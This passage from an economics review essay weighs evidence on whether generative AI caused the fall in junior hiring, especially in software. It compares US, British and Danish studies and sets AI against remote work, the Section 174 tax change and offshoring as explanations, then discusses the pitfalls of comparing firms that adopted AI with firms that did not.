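The remote-work score also has an advantage over the AI score because it is based on how many adverts in an occupation offered remote or hybrid work, whereas the AI score is a rating of what a model could do in principle. A score based on behaviour will usually predict behaviour better. Lambert and Schindler simulated errors in the AI score and concluded that these would have to be implausibly large to produce their result. But their simulations assumed random errors, and the AI ratings could be systematically wrong, for example by understating how much AI can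 do in jobs where tools have improved fastest.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could to the payroll records, and found that AI exposure still predicted a falling junior share of new hires. The two teams used different data, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues defined juniors by age, while Lambert and Schindler used a data company's classification of each job's seniority. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked separately at jobs that people can't do from home. Even among these, young people's employment grew more slowly in the more exposed occupations, such as bank tellers, filing clerks and receptionists, and remote work can hardly explain that difference.

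Lambert and Schindler also compared firms whose mixes of jobs were similarly suited to remote work and AI. They found that firms that had advertised remote jobs in 2021–2022 hired a smaller share of juniors in 2023–2025. This is better evidence for software, because it compares firms instead of occupations.

But firms that took up remote work also took up AI faster. Schubert (2026), in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, estimates that a rise of 10 percentage points in a firm's remote hiring in 2021–2022 increased the share of its adverts mentioning generative AI in 2023–2024 by 0.4 percentage points. That is a large effect, since few adverts mentioned generative AI at all. To isolate the effect of remote work, Schubert used the pressure on firms to offer it because rivals in the same local job markets did. He argues that remote work forced firms to invest in cloud systems, shared data and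 technical staff, which later made AI easier to introduce.

If Schubert is right, some of the apparent effect of remote work on juniors may come from AI, in firms that were readier for it because they already worked remotely. Some of the apparent effect of AI may also come from poor supervision of beginners who rarely meet their colleagues. Lambert and Schindler see their finding as a reason for optimism, because firms can learn to train people remotely.

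### Taxes and work sent abroad

Until 2022, an American firm could deduct the full cost of developing software in the year it spent the money. A change to Section 174 of the tax code then made firms spread the deduction over five years. A startup that earned $1 million and spent all of it on developers would have owed no tax under the old rule. In the first year under the new rule, it could have deducted only $100,000, so at a rate of 21% it would have owed $189,000 despite making no profit. In July 2025, Congress restored the immediate deduction for work done in the United States.

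The tax change gave software firms a reason to hire less, but it doesn't explain well why junior hiring in particular fell. The rule applied equally to senior salaries, which are larger. Lambert and Schindler found that juniors' share of hiring also fell in Britain, Canada and Australia, which have their own tax laws. Young workers' employment in exposed jobs also kept falling after July 2025, though firms may take more than a year to respond. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the tax change can't explain the general pattern, because the gap remains when technology firms and computer occupations are excluded. The tax change may still have made things worse for young developers in 2022 and 2023.

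Moving work abroad is the least tested of the explanations. It could well affect beginners most, because firms can send away narrow, well-specified tasks more easily than decisions about what to build. It also fits Lambert and Schindler's study, which covers only high-wage countries. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite the tellers and receptionists as evidence against it, since firms can't easily move a reception desk to another country. Again, this is better evidence about the economy than about software. Testing it for developers would require counting junior jobs at the same firms' offices in countries such as India or Poland, and none of these studies does so.

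### Firms that adopted AI and firms that did not

Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't avoids some of the problems with exposure scores. Hosseini and Lichtinger did this for the United States, and Humlum and Vestergaard did it for Denmark in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026). Bouke Klein Teeselink's British study, often mentioned alongside these two, compares firms by how exposed their workers are to AI and doesn't observe whether the firms use it. King's College London's *New study reveals early impact of AI on job market in UK* (2025) describes his results.

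| Country | Data | What counts as AI use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | CVs and adverts from 281,000 firms, 2015 to March 2025 | The firm advertised a job that involved building generative AI into its work | Junior employment about 9% lower after six quarters, relative to other firms; no break in the trend for seniors |
| Britain | Millions of adverts and LinkedIn profiles, 2021 to 2025 | Not observed; firms ranked by exposure | Employment fell at highly exposed firms, mostly in junior jobs |
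| Denmark | Surveys of workers and workplaces, linked to government employment records | Survey answers about AI chatbots | No effect on earnings or hours; effects above 2% ruled out |

Hosseini and Lichtinger published their paper in August 2025 and revised it in May 2026. They searched 199 million job adverts for terms such as "LLM" and "prompt engineering", then used a language model to pick out the jobs that involved putting AI to use inside the firm. They identified 10,433 firms that had adopted AI, fewer than 4% of the firms in the study. Junior employment at these firms moved in parallel with junior employment at other firms from 2015 to 2022, then began to drop in the first quarter of 2023.

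The drop came from reduced hiring. Adopters hired about four fewer juniors per quarter than they would have if their hiring had changed as it did at other firms. The paper reports this as a reduction of about 80%, because the average firm in the data had hired five juniors a quarter. But adopters are much larger and hired about 30 people a quarter, roughly half of them juniors, so for them four fewer is a cut of about 25%.

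Within firms that adopted AI, junior employment in AI-exposed occupations fell by about 7% relative to that in less exposed ones, while senior employment in the same occupations kept rising. These firms also removed AI-exposed tasks from their junior job adverts but not from their senior ones, though that result is only marginally significant. An industry-wide slump wouldn't obviously cause any of these changes.

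The timing makes it harder to attribute the fall to AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger count a firm as an AI adopter for the whole study period if it advertised for someone to introduce AI at any time up to March 2025. Only about 30 firms a month did so before 2023, and the monthly number peaked in August 2023. Most adopters had therefore not yet advertised for such a role when their junior employment began to fall in early 2023.

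A second analysis follows each firm from the date of its own first AI advert. Junior employment shows no unusual movement in the two years before the advert, starts to fall about two quarters after it, and is 8% lower after two years. Taken alone, this is the best evidence in any of these studies that AI reduces junior hiring. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that firms cut back in anticipation of AI, because the fall should then have come before the advert. Perhaps the earliest adopters caused most of the drop in 2023, or many firms were using AI well before they advertised for it.

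Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study reached a very different result. An earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, used surveys from late 2023 and 2024 of 25,000 workers and 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI. Chatbots were already widespread, most employers encouraged them, and workers reported benefits. Yet earnings and hours had not changed measurably two years after ChatGPT's launch. This was also true of heavy users, early adopters and early-career jobs. The March 2026 version kept the near-zero estimates but gave more weight to how much the work itself had changed. Humlum said in RFBerlin's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* that the changes "have not yet surfaced in workers' paychecks".

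Iscenko and Curto Millet point out that early-career employment fell in Denmark too, but that Humlum and Vestergaard's comparisons showed no sign that AI was responsible. If that is right, something other than AI can cause a fall that looks like the American one.

### Why comparisons of adopters can mislead

Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) identify several problems with studies of this kind, including that adopters already differed from other firms before they adopted AI. In the American data, adopters had an average of 546 employees, compared with 108 at other firms. Juniors made up 41% of staff at adopters and 55% at other firms, and 24% of adopters were in the information industry, compared with 6% of other firms. Firms like the adopters might have cut junior hiring after 2022 even without AI.

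Hosseini and Lichtinger partly address other explanations for the fall. They compare juniors with seniors in the same firm and allow for industry trends that affect the two groups differently, and the fall remains. They also found that firms that adopted AI had not reacted more strongly than other firms to surprise changes in interest rates between 2015 and 2021. But rates did not rise in those years nearly as fast as they did later, when they rose five percentage points in 16 months.

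Measuring adoption is also difficult. A firm whose programmers use Copilot every day counts as a non-adopter if it has never advertised an AI job. Suppose AI cuts junior employment by 10%, and 30% of the supposed non-adopters are using it. Junior employment would then fall 10% among adopters and 3% among the others, so comparing the two groups would understate AI's effect as a fall of about 7%. In Denmark, most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbots, which left few workplaces without AI to compare with.

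The most serious problem is that AI can affect the firms that don't use it. Suppose two firms have 100 juniors each. One adopts AI, cuts its prices to win customers, and keeps all its juniors. The other loses business and drops to 90. Comparing the two would suggest that AI raised junior employment by 11%, even though ten jobs have gone. If instead the adopter cuts ten juniors and its rival hires five of them, the comparison shows a 14% fall, but total junior employment has fallen by only 2.5%. The American 9% and the Danish zero therefore don't measure how many junior jobs AI has removed across each country as a whole.

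### Where the findings clash

Some of the findings that seem to conflict are compatible. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite Gimbel, Kinder, Kendall and Lee (2025), who found no break in overall American employment trends after ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found no such break, and a decline confined to young people in some occupations is too small to show up in the national total.

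The disagreement about adverts matters more for software. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that junior and senior adverts in AI-exposed occupations had fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022, whereas Westby and colleagues found that junior developer adverts fell by 14–15% relative to senior ones. Both used Lightcast's data, but the first study covers all exposed occupations and the second only software. Their different definitions of "junior" may matter just as much. Iscenko and Curto Millet used Lightcast's seniority labels, which are inferred from the job title and description. Westby and colleagues used the years of experience the advert asked for, and found that these rose mainly because employers asked for more within the same job titles. If a "Software Engineer" advert starts asking for five years instead of two, Lightcast's label may not change, so the first study would not pick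 up the increase.

The American and Danish adoption studies are the hardest to reconcile. Their dates explain little of the disagreement, since the Danish study runs to about two years after ChatGPT's release and the American one only a few months longer. The kind of adoption may explain more. Encouraging staff to use a chatbot is a much smaller step than recruiting people to build AI into the firm's work, and it may take the larger step to change whom a firm hires. The Danish study also measures earnings and hours, which would barely move if firms kept their existing staff and hired slightly fewer beginners, though its separate results for early-career jobs make this explanation less convincing. The American study may also not have fully controlled for differences between adopters and other firms. Linking a survey like the Danish one to American payroll records would help settle the question.

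The British evidence doesn't settle whether AI caused the fall in junior hiring. Klein Teeselink's results agree with the American ones, but he told Singh (2026), in *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*, that his method compares both occupations and firms, and his measure of exposure is open to Lambert and Schindler's objection about remote work. They found that this objection holds in four countries, including Britain.

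All these adoption studies use data that end before coding agents came into wide use. The payroll records run to June 2026, but ADP removes firms' names, so nobody can match them to a list of firms that use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried a rougher test, grouping states by how much people there use Claude. Employment of young people in the jobs most exposed to AI fell about 19% in the states with the heaviest use and least in the states with the lightest, as one would expect if AI were the cause. But the states where people use Claude most are probably also those where technology firms hired most in 2021, so this comparison has the same problem as the others.
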